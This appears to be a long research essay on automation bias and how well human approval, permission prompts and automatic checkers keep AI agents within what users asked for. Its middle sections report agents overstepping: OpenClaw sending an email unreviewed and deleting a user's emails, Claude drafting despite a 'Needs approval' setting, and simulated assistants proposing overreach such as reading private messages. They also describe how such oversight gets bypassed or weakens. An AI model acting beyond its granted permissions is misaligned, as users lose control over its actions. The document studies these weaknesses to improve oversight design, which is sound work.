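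## Do people notice when a machine's proposal is wrong?

If neither the request nor a permission checker stops an agent from going too far, the last safeguard is often the user, who reviews the proposal and decides whether to allow it. This check matters even more with proactive agents, because they make proposals without a request. When the illustrator asks for a reminder, she has to decide what she wants to happen, but when her agent proposes a finished one, she only has to decide whether anything is wrong with it.

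Psychologists have studied how well people do this second job, mostly with pilots and doctors. They divide automation bias into two errors. A commission error is following a machine's wrong output, such as sending a final notice to a client who has until April to pay. An omission error is missing something because the machine didn't flag it. If the agent asks about the magazine but overlooks another client who owes money, she may overlook that client too, since she no longer goes through the accounts herself.

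### Students in a simulated cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both errors in an experiment published in 1999. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, half of them with a computer aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes the set-up. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. The aid alerted students to these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers warned them that the aid could make mistakes but said that the gauges and the map were always right.

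The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction six times. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Although the correct information was on the same screen, students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and only one student followed none.

The students underestimated the aid. On average they thought it caught 81% of events, when it caught 94%. They knew it was fallible but still didn't check it enough. Those who made more errors of both kinds were more likely to say that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map.

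Even so, the aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. But whether a user's approval works as a safeguard depends on how people do when the machine is wrong.

Skitka's group also tested some remedies on 144 more students. Some worked in pairs, some were instructed to verify whatever the aid told them, and half saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction. None of these made a significant difference. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced only one of them. Students who heard the explanation followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The second member of each pair also had multiplication problems to do, so an undistracted partner might have helped more. Still, the results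 suggest that a line asking the illustrator to "please review this draft" would achieve little.

Professional pilots also act on false automated warnings. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The pilots had heard beforehand about five other signs of fire they could look for. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, then said on a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

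Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots explaining their decisions were likely to "remember" cues that had not been there. A user who sincerely says she checked a draft could be making the same mistake. In the same study, pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. If asking for something makes people feel accountable for it, as Shneiderman believed, this finding would support requiring explicit requests. However, the researchers found this pattern only when they went back over the data, and their attempt to make some pilots more accountable than others had no significant effect.

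The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that both experts and novices monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't overcome this. People mostly use assistants because they have other things to do, so their attention is likely to be divided when they check a proposal.

### Pilots who had to consent

The cockpit arrangement closest to a permission prompt is "management by consent", in which an automated system proposes a goal or an action and the operator has to agree. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Every descent contained a conflict that should have made the pilot object.

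An earlier paper, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), distinguishes two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the clearance makes no sense, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine, but the automation does less than the pilot expects, does more, or carries it out in an undesirable way.

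The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and let the automation go ahead. They missed implementation conflicts particularly often, and were most likely to do so when the automation did more than they expected. A person approving an agent's proposal is in much the same position when the agent overreaches.

One explanation, from Olson (2001) in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, is that pilots in highly automated cockpits no longer scan all their instruments and instead check the readings that would confirm the system is doing what they expect. On some aircraft, changing the landing runway in the flight computer also deletes the altitude restrictions for the approach. Pilots often don't look for this because they don't expect it. The illustrator might similarly check that the reminder has the right client and amount, and not notice that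 the agent has also copied in the editor's boss.

An explicit request should help a user catch some errors more than others. If she asked for a friendly reminder and the agent drafts a final notice, she can compare the draft with her request. If the agent drafts the friendly reminder but adds something she didn't ask for, she may stop checking once she sees the reminder she expected.

Olson also describes a 1999 simulator experiment in which one system loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically. Pilots using it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to a higher altitude. Typing in a clearance is not quite the same as making a request, because the instruction comes from someone else. But the result is some of the best evidence that people take in more when they have to enter an instruction themselves than when they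 only have to accept it.

People also make mistakes when they enter instructions. Olson lists wrong entries as a common cause of deviations from air traffic control's instructions, and describes the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 flying to Cali, Colombia. The crew meant to fly to a point called Rozo but entered "R", which the computer matched to a beacon in nearly the opposite direction, with no way to check that this was the point they intended. The aircraft turned round while descending among mountains and hit the ground.

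Too much faith in the machine doesn't fully explain the missed conflicts. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) links poor detection to high trust in air traffic control, but also to low trust in the automation. Telling users to be suspicious of their agents may therefore do little good if they don't know what to look for.

### When the machine chooses the action

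Across 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation, people generally performed better with more automation while it worked, but worse when it broke down and they had to take over. The average rank correlation between degree of automation and performance was 0.51 during routine operation and −0.34 after a breakdown.

The trade-off looked steepest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do, although only six experiments covered that shift. For the illustrator, this is the difference between an agent that lists her late invoices and one that drafts an email for her to approve. The comparison is indirect because an agent that drafts the wrong email has produced something plausible rather than broken down, and a plausible mistake may be harder to notice.

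### Radiologists and a wrong rating

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested how radiologists respond to plausible but wrong proposals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, says the study provides the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying mammogram findings. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, to establish the system's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

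| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the machine's suggestion was wrong. The three experience groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so those cases alone would not have shown which readers could catch a mistake.

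The drop is probably larger than the harm done by the bad suggestions, because correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column above what the radiologists would have achieved on their own. But the pattern fits the cockpit results. The radiologists were trained to read images themselves and had the image in front of them, yet a wrong rating from a machine still misled most of them.

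### Doctors given faulty advice by a language model

The reasons a language model gives with its answer could help a doctor spot a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. Recent trials have tested this by planting errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

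Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the average difference across all six cases was 14 percentage points. If the three cases without errors were unaffected, scores in the other three fell by about 28 points.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the advice, although they didn't have to. There was still considerable potential for harm, even though showing a machine's answer only to people who ask for it may seem like a good way to keep them thinking.

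A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a remedy. Seventy-two doctors with AI training saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a score and a red, amber or green light based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors.

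Unlike the word "Verify" in the cockpit study, the light showed doctors which recommendations to doubt, which probably explains why it worked better. But doctors were also relying on more machines, and a green light on a bad recommendation could make things worse.

Outside medicine and aviation, most people checking an agent's work are not experts. Xu and colleagues tested nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, on diagnosing skin conditions with an AI that explained itself. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. The doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong. Xu suggests that experts compare an explanation with what they already know, while laypeople treat it as part of the evidence.

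If both of Xu's figures are percentage points, laypeople benefit on average from using the AI whenever it is right more than about 62% of the time, since 0.62 × 13 roughly equals 0.38 × 21. A person can therefore be quite bad at catching a machine's mistakes and still be better off using it, but this doesn't make their approval a reliable check on those mistakes.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

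Stating a request means deciding what you want before the agent shows you anything. The nearest equivalent in these experiments is having people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Designers call a step like this a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think about a problem before they can rely on the machine.

In Xu's study, both doctors and laypeople who saw the AI's recommendation first deferred to it more. Deference was particularly strong among doctors who saw an explanation before making their own judgement.

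Deferring less to a machine is an improvement only if the machine is wrong often enough. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see an AI's analysis of written cases either before or after giving their own. Doctors who gave their own analysis first scored 75% alone and 82% after seeing the AI's, while those who saw the AI's first scored 85%. The three-point gap was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect a gap of that size reliably.

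Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the test closest to a decision about a patient. The AI alone scored 87%, so these doctors were usually right to follow it. Making their own judgment first protects people from a machine's errors partly by making them less willing to take its good advice, which hurts their performance more when the machine is better.

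The trial also gives some idea of how much effort going first adds. Among doctors who followed the instructions, those who went first took 723 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI's analysis first. They didn't seem to mind: 98% said they enjoyed working with the tool, compared with 96% in the other group. An extra minute and a half is acceptable for a diagnosis but would be a lot for a reminder email. If the illustrator has to write down what she wants before she can see the agent's draft, she has already done most of the work of asking for it.

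Everett and colleagues also found that when doctors thought they were getting a second opinion, the AI was sometimes copying theirs. The system was supposed to analyse each case independently, but it could see the doctor's answers when the doctor went first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had.

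Users usually want an agent to follow their lead when it carries out a request, but this is less helpful when they have a fact wrong. If an illustrator says that a magazine is late and asks for a reminder, she would want the agent to check the due date instead of taking her word for it. One solution is to hide her view from the agent until it has done its own check. This is easy enough for a date but makes no sense for the tone of an email.

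### Too little reliance

Some studies find that people use a machine's advice too little. The trial *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024) gave 50 doctors their usual resources and gave half of them a language model as well. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so doctors would probably have done better by copying its answers.

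Doctors benefited from the AI in Everett's trial, which used the same cases and scoring as the earlier trial and an AI that performed about as well on its own. The difference in results seems to come from how the AI was set up. In the earlier trial, doctors had to work out what to ask, while Everett's system analysed every case and listed where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor. If an agent waits to be asked, people may get little out of it even when it could help them.

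Doctors in real clinics may also be less suggestible than doctors reading written cases. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors were adopting a chatbot's assessments of patients they were about to see. The notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help could not be reliably distinguished from those of doctors who didn't, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This suggests the doctors weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but the trial didn't plant errors, so it can't show how many they would have caught.

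### Checking a proposal against a preference

Nearly all these tasks have a right answer. The students' gauges were always correct, and a panel of experts can judge whether a diagnosis is right. Some of the details the illustrator checks also have right answers, including the amount, the address and the due date, and the evidence on automation bias should apply fairly directly to those. But she is also judging whether she wants to send the email at all, and she has no external reference to check that against.

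The user may be much better at recognizing proposals she doesn't want than at checking facts. The doctors in Xu's study resisted bad advice because they had knowledge to compare it with, and she knows best who her clients are and how she likes to treat them. If the agent proposes something she clearly doesn't want, such as suing a friend, she will refuse.

A user has less of an advantage in spotting a wrong proposal when her wishes are vague. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more to a machine as its output becomes harder to check independently. A user with no settled view about late fees has little to check a proposed late fee against. She could ask herself how she feels about it, but she would already have read the agent's draft, and the experiments on autocomplete suggest that the draft may have changed her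 feelings.

People are also poor judges of whether a machine has influenced them for the better. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. The rankings became more accurate for 65 students and less accurate for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so they could tell that it had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was an improvement. The researchers could tell because they had the correct diagnosis. If an agent talks the illustrator into a late fee, there is no correct answer to check her decision against, and the best available evidence of what she wanted would be something she said before she saw the proposal.

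## Do permission prompts stop actions nobody asked for?

A permission prompt often has to catch an action that the agent can carry out correctly but the user never requested, whereas in most experiments on automation bias, the machine gets a fact wrong. If users reliably refused unrequested actions, approval could replace explicit requests, because an agent could propose anything and only the wanted actions would go ahead. Ting Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with people who don't work in software. When prompts covered every action, participants approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. Two designs that prompted them less often did not lower that rate.

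### One simulated day, three ways to give permission

Yan preregistered the main analyses, recruited American adults through a user-testing service in August 2026, and analysed results from 113 of them. Each person supervised an AI assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, with email and calendar work in the morning, an airport trip in the afternoon and tidying up in the evening. Eleven served the day's stated goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. The assistant had no access to anyone's real accounts or money.

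Participants worked under one of three designs. In the first, 34 people had to allow or deny all 18 actions. In the second, 44 people decided on only ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach, because an AI model had already reviewed the actions and cleared the other eight. In the third, 35 people first set a standing rule of "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five of the necessary actions, such as looking up the travel time, fit none of these kinds and ran automatically.

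All three groups read the same plain descriptions of the actions, which included the amount, recipient or data involved. The descriptions did not indicate whether an action was part of the assigned task, so people had to work that out themselves.

### What people approved

The table gives the share of prompts that people approved for each overreach action. The last column covers only those whose own rule was "ask", which was 23 to 31 of the 35 people, depending on the action.

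| Overreach action | Asked about everything | Model review | Own rule said "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
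| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Nearly everyone approved the phone call, which cost nothing and might have saved a wasted journey. Far fewer let the assistant tell the public that they were away from home. So people distinguished between the actions, and in the first two groups the prompts stopped more than half of the overreach. But about a third of those asked about everything let the assistant read their private messages, which none of the day's goals called for, and about as many let it permanently delete a work record.

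The people who had written rules were the least protected. An average of 4.2 of the seven overreach actions went ahead per person in this group, compared with 2.8 for people asked about everything and 3.2 for people with model review. After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan estimates that the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group asked about everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the model-review group (3.2 to 25.8). Only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let nearly all the necessary actions through.

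The 66.8% approval rate in the rules group isn't directly comparable with the other two. Anyone who strongly objected to an assistant reading their messages could have chosen "never", which would leave the more relaxed people to answer the prompts. But this can't explain the whole gap. The 35 people faced 245 overreach actions and approved 133 by hand. Even if we treat every action decided by a rule as a refusal, the approval rate is 54.3%, which is still higher than in either of the other groups.

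The study can't show why people who chose "ask me first" approved more. Perhaps they feel they have already been careful and treat the prompt as a formality.

### Rules that put off the decision

Most of the standing rules people set left the decision until the assistant proposed an action, although the rules were meant to let people decide calmly beforehand. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow", and 16 of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four kinds of action. As a result, people approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group when prompted, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

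Choosing "ask" was reasonable because the categories were so broad. A rule of never spending money would have stopped the lounge pass, but also the ride to the airport. The "never" rules that people wrote blocked 31 overreach actions and 11 necessary ones. The exception was private information, where every action was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked nothing necessary. People couldn't have known this in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask" there too.

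Before the day began, participants had also answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own, including whether it should post a public update they hadn't asked for. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group answered "never" to such a question and later got a prompt about the matching action. They approved the action in 24 of those cases (43%). If what people say before they see a proposal is the best evidence of what they want, they fairly often approved actions they didn't want. An interpretation more favorable to the prompts is that participants may have found the general question more alarming than the actual case.

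Yan asked participants to rate their control, effort, uncertainty, understanding and willingness to use the system, and found no reliable difference between the rules group and either of the other groups on any of these ratings. Participants reported high control under all three designs, including the one that let most of the overreach through.

The rules didn't clearly save time either. They cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people still spent 129 seconds on permissions, including the time spent writing the rules, compared with 142 seconds without them. That difference could easily be due to chance. The saving would presumably grow over weeks of use, because people would write the rules only once.

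A real product would also have to work out which rule applies to which action. In the study, a researcher had checked this beforehand. Yan built an automatic version, in which a language model sorts software tools into categories by reading their descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked, and stopped 4% of those it should have left alone. Sending doubtful cases to the user reduced the share of missed tools to 11% and raised the share of wrongly stopped tools to 7%, but the user can still click "allow" in those cases.

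### What an approval is evidence of

The study did not measure how many people would have asked for these seven actions if the assistant had waited. Measuring this would take a fourth group, given the same day and an assistant that did only what they typed. Some people might well have asked for travel insurance. In the fast-food experiments, far more customers accepted a smaller portion than asked for one. Requests could also be much rarer than approvals here, but that is a guess from a very different setting.

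Without that comparison, 40.3% isn't an error rate, because someone who approved the $12 insurance may have been glad of the suggestion. The figure does show that people will approve much more than the task they were given, so permission prompts can't be relied on to keep an agent within its instructions.

The simulation could have distorted the results in either direction. Participants may have been careless because the $25 was imaginary and the messages weren't theirs. But they may also have paid more attention than real users would, since these decisions were their only task for about 11 minutes. The illustrator, for example, would be answering her agent's questions in the middle of a drawing.

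Recruitment was also a problem. Yan's software at first assigned people to the three designs at random, but too few ended up writing rules, so all later recruits went to that group. The result held without the late recruits. Among the 94 people originally assigned at random, the rules group blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the group asked about everything and 19.0 points less than the model-review group. But only 16 of those 94 were in the rules group, fewer than an even split would normally produce. If some people gave up at the extra step of writing rules, those who continued may have been more obliging than average.

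Finally, the three designs differed in several ways at once, so the study can't show that writing rules makes people approve more.

### Learning to click "yes"

Eighteen prompts is fewer than a user would see in a normal day. Security researchers have long known that people respond less and less to a warning that keeps appearing without consequences, which psychologists call habituation. Early examples came from phones and browsers. In 2012, Felt and colleagues studied Android phones, which then displayed an app's permissions at installation. Yan cites their work for the finding that people overlook or misunderstand such requests. Web browsers used to interrupt people with warnings about a site's security certificate. The cause was usually a badly configured but harmless site, so people learned that clicking through did them no harm. Michael and Roesner review this history in *How Agents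 Ask for Permission* (2026) and conclude that people often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them.

Skipping a prompt isn't necessarily stupid. Suppose that reading one properly takes time c, that a fraction p of prompts are harmful, and that reading always catches the harm, which would otherwise cost L. Reading is worthwhile only if

p × L > c

If reading a prompt takes ten seconds and one prompt in a thousand is for a harmful action, reading every prompt is worthwhile only if the harm would be worse than losing 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. A clumsy reminder to a client might not be that bad for the illustrator, but a legal threat to her best client certainly would be. She has to estimate the probability of harm from experience, so after several hundred harmless prompts her estimate will be close to zero, even when the next prompt is for the legal threat.

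### What programmers do with prompts

Programmers who use coding agents answer far more permission prompts than anyone else. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of them. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Users could approve 97% of prompts even if they read every word, because most of what a coding agent does is routine. To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands, so the danger was detectable.

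Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. That looks like habituation, although the people who had long sessions may have differed in other ways. The early figure is more worrying because testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands before they had much time to get tired, so fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure.

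Yan's participants did much better than the testers, refusing about 60% of the overreach when asked about everything. They read sentences such as "Read your private messages", whereas the testers read computer commands in the middle of other work. The testers also had nothing at stake, since the code belonged to the study. Anthropic published the experiment to explain why it was replacing most prompts with automatic checks, so it had a reason to want manual review to look bad. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, points out that the automatic checker would still have missed 11% of the commands, but he accepts the finding about prompts. He writes that asking people to click "OK" every few steps is "clearly not going to result in safe ...".

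Some users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands in advance, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Users also seem to supervise less as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users give it more autonomy, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

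OpenAI has seen the same thing among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, 720 would have stopped to wait for a person under manual approval. That is about one in every 14 actions, often for something as routine as a simple script. According to the paper, some people respond by turning off the restrictions, some approve commands they don't fully understand, and others write broad rules. A "sizable minority" had allowed every command beginning with the word "python", which in practice allows any program to run. One person had permanently allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no restrictions.

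These standing rules are the opposite of those in Yan's study, where people new to the system wrote "ask" 114 times and "allow" 10 times. The programmers had already answered hundreds or thousands of prompts. People may choose "ask" before they know what it's like to be asked, and "allow" afterwards. Finding out would take a study that followed the same people for months. If so, the illustrator's cautious rule about client emails will protect her least once she is used to her agent, which is also when she is likely to give it more to do.

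### Wanting a prompt for something you asked for

Users can want a permission prompt even when they're satisfied with what the agent produced. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, for five everyday tasks. One task was to write to a professor, and the agent sent the email without showing it to the student first. The students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, on a scale from 1 to 5. The email averaged 4.65, and the other four tasks averaged between 2.40 and 2.85. All 20 complained that the agent hadn't asked for confirmation, though most thought the email was adequate or good.

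Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases where the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted beyond what she would have authorised. The term doesn't quite fit their own example, because the task was to draft and send an email. One student admitted having told the agent to send the email once it was written. The student had not yet seen the wording, and still wanted a pause: "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context."

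So a request and a prompt serve somewhat different purposes. The request establishes that the user wants an email sent, and the prompt lets her check that this is the email she had in mind. Yan's figures are about using prompts for the first purpose and provide little evidence about the second, for which a prompt with a proper preview might work quite well.

The email task was unusual in several ways at once, since the message went to another person, couldn't be recalled and reflected on the student. Students least wanted to be asked for approval when the agent checked a final assignment before submission. That task had higher stakes, but the agent only gave advice. All the students also did the tasks in the same order. No group got a preview, so the study can't show how carefully students would have read one. The students' wish to be asked is weak evidence that asking works, given how in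 control Yan's participants felt while approving overreach.

### Fewer prompts

Yan's model-review group is a small test of whether asking less often counters habituation. People in this group answered 10 prompts instead of 18, and knew that the assistant would ask only when it was unsure whether an action fitted the request, so each prompt was a mild warning. They still approved 46.1% of the overreach, no better than the 40.3% among people who answered all 18. Fewer prompts didn't make people more careful from the start, but they could still help someone who answers hundreds a week, since 18 may be too few to cause habituation.

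Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The agents mostly relied either on constant prompts or on automatic reviewers that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that had a permission setting, and users could not approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which worked in a remote browser, had no such settings and opened Gmail freely.

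A setting that requires approval doesn't always produce a prompt. With Claude's email permission set to "Needs approval", Michael and Roesner saw it create a draft without asking. Claude explained that it had inferred permission from their request. That inference seems sensible for a draft, which is easy to delete, but the user had chosen a setting that left the decision to her, and she could stop this behaviour only by cutting off Claude's access to the tool.

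### Plainer prompts

Another remedy is for prompts to say clearly what an action will do. The gap between the coding testers and Yan's participants is consistent with plain language helping, though too much else differed to be sure. Plain language evidently isn't enough, because people approved "Read your private messages," and that wording can't have confused them.

People seem to look harder at a plan than at a single step. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of individual permission requests. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since a rejected plan may only need a small change. But a plan describes the whole job before any of it has happened, so the user can compare it with what she asked for much more easily than she could the fortieth command in a series.

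In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, software practitioners cared not only whether an action was allowed but also whether it matched what they had wanted, whether they could undo it and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. The paper recommends that permission systems separate "what an agent may do from what the user actually asked for".

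A prompt could state in one line that the action is not part of the request. None of Yan's prompts did, so it is unknown whether such a line would have changed people's answers. Adding one looks feasible, at least for cases like these, since the reviewing model passed all seven overreach actions to the user along with only three necessary ones. The illustrator would then see "You asked for a reminder. This also adds a late fee", so she would know which part to think about, though after a few months she might skip that line too.

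### Remembered answers

A third approach is to learn from the user's earlier decisions so that she doesn't have to repeat them. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) predicts which data a user would let an agent use, and concludes that a good predictor can substantially reduce the number of decisions people make. The predictor would still need to ask when its confidence was low, and to let people correct its mistakes and withdraw permissions.

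The weakness of such a system is its training data. A predictor trained on the clicks of Yan's rules group would learn to approve two-thirds of the overreach that reached them, and the user would no longer get the chance to refuse. If it learned instead from the questions they answered beforehand, it would refuse many actions that they later allowed. The designer has to decide whether the clicks or the earlier answers count as the user's preference, and accuracy at predicting clicks doesn't settle that.

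A system can also apply a single answer too broadly. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a system for comparing permission designs and tested six in three scenarios. One design turns a single decision into a broader rule, and Yan notes that in these tests a rule that suited one case did not always suit a later one. Brigham and colleagues give the example of a stranger who emails to ask for the details of a family reunion. Only the user knows whether the stranger is a cousin. Permission to reply to one cousin does not justify replying to the next person who claims to be one.

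*Janus* is more optimistic about prompts than Yan's study. It found that user input can significantly strengthen privacy and security, and that AI help can reduce the mental effort this takes. No single design was best everywhere. But simulated users answered the prompts, so the benefit depends on how carefully the researchers set them to answer. Brigham and colleagues also say that designs must allow for permission fatigue.

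Users also need a way to change or revoke a permission after granting it. Only six of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly allowed this. Two others updated their rules based on users' choices but gave them no way to stop or reverse the updates. Commercial agents were generally better at this, but Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to withdraw access to a folder from a session that already had it.

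Yan suggests narrower rules based on repeated decisions. If the illustrator has approved several reminders to the same magazine, the agent could offer a rule covering reminders to that magazine and keep asking about every other client. She wouldn't have to choose between "never send anything" and "ask me every time", and she would know fairly precisely what she was agreeing to. But the agent would propose the rule, and she would accept it by clicking on a prompt.

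## What is lost when an agent must wait to be asked?

The illustrator can ask only for things that occur to her. Suppose freelancers in her country must register for sales tax within 30 days of earning more than a certain amount in a year, and she has never heard of the rule. A payment on March 3 takes her past the limit. Her agent reads her accounts and could easily work out that she has until April 2 to register. But if it only responds to requests, it won't tell her, and she will miss the deadline.

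Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Understanding*, use the term "epistemic incompleteness" for cases where someone can make progress only by dealing with unknown unknowns, which are gaps in her knowledge that she isn't aware of. Someone who has forgotten the date of a tax deadline can look it up, but someone who has never heard of the deadline needs another person, or a machine, to raise the subject. Kaur and colleagues conclude from philosophy and earlier research that proactivity is sometimes an "epistemic necessity". They don't test this claim, but the tax example seems hard to dispute.

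Kaur and colleagues are just as worried about what an agent might do once it has spotted a gap. They distinguish an agent's autonomy from its commitment, meaning how consequential an action is, how hard it is to undo and how far it closes off alternatives. An agent that mentions the tax deadline and one that files the registration form have both acted without being asked, but filing the form commits the illustrator to much more. They want commitment to depend on how well the agent understands the situation, so that when its understanding is weak, anything it does is reversible.

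A warning is enough in the tax case. The agent can tell her that she passed the limit on March 3 and has until April 2 to register. She can then ask it to register her, call an accountant, or point out that the payment was her sister repaying a loan and doesn't count as income. If it was a loan repayment, an agent that registered her unasked would have signed her up for tax returns by mistake. So the example is a good argument for letting agents warn users unprompted, but it doesn't show that they should act without being asked.

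Warnings have drawbacks too. The agent has to read the user's accounts without being asked, and if it warns her about everything, she will learn to skip its messages, as people do with permission prompts. A warning can also come too late. If someone starts emptying her bank account at 3 a.m., a message she reads at breakfast won't save the money. She could have set a standing rule to freeze the account after suspicious payments, but only if she had thought of the danger beforehand. In an emergency nobody foresaw, an agent that has to wait for permission may allow harm it could have prevented.

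### The articulation barrier

People who know what they need may still struggle to ask for it. Jakob Nielsen, a usability consultant, named this the articulation barrier. Nielsen (2023) argues in *The Articulation Barrier* that systems like ChatGPT favour people who write well, and that academics and journalists overlook this because they write well themselves. He estimates that half the population of rich countries can't write well enough to use ChatGPT effectively, and that only about 10% can make advanced use of such systems.

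These figures are guesses. Nielsen based them on international tests of adult reading, in which about half the people in most rich countries scored below the level needed to follow a longer text. He found no comparable data on writing, and he didn't measure how well anyone wrote prompts. Someone who reads poorly can still type "tell the magazine to pay me", and a capable agent will understand. The barrier is probably more serious for complicated requests. When a department head writes a specification for new software, Nielsen puts the chance of getting what the department needs at "close to nil". Good writing wouldn't fully solve that problem, because people often don't know exactly what they need.

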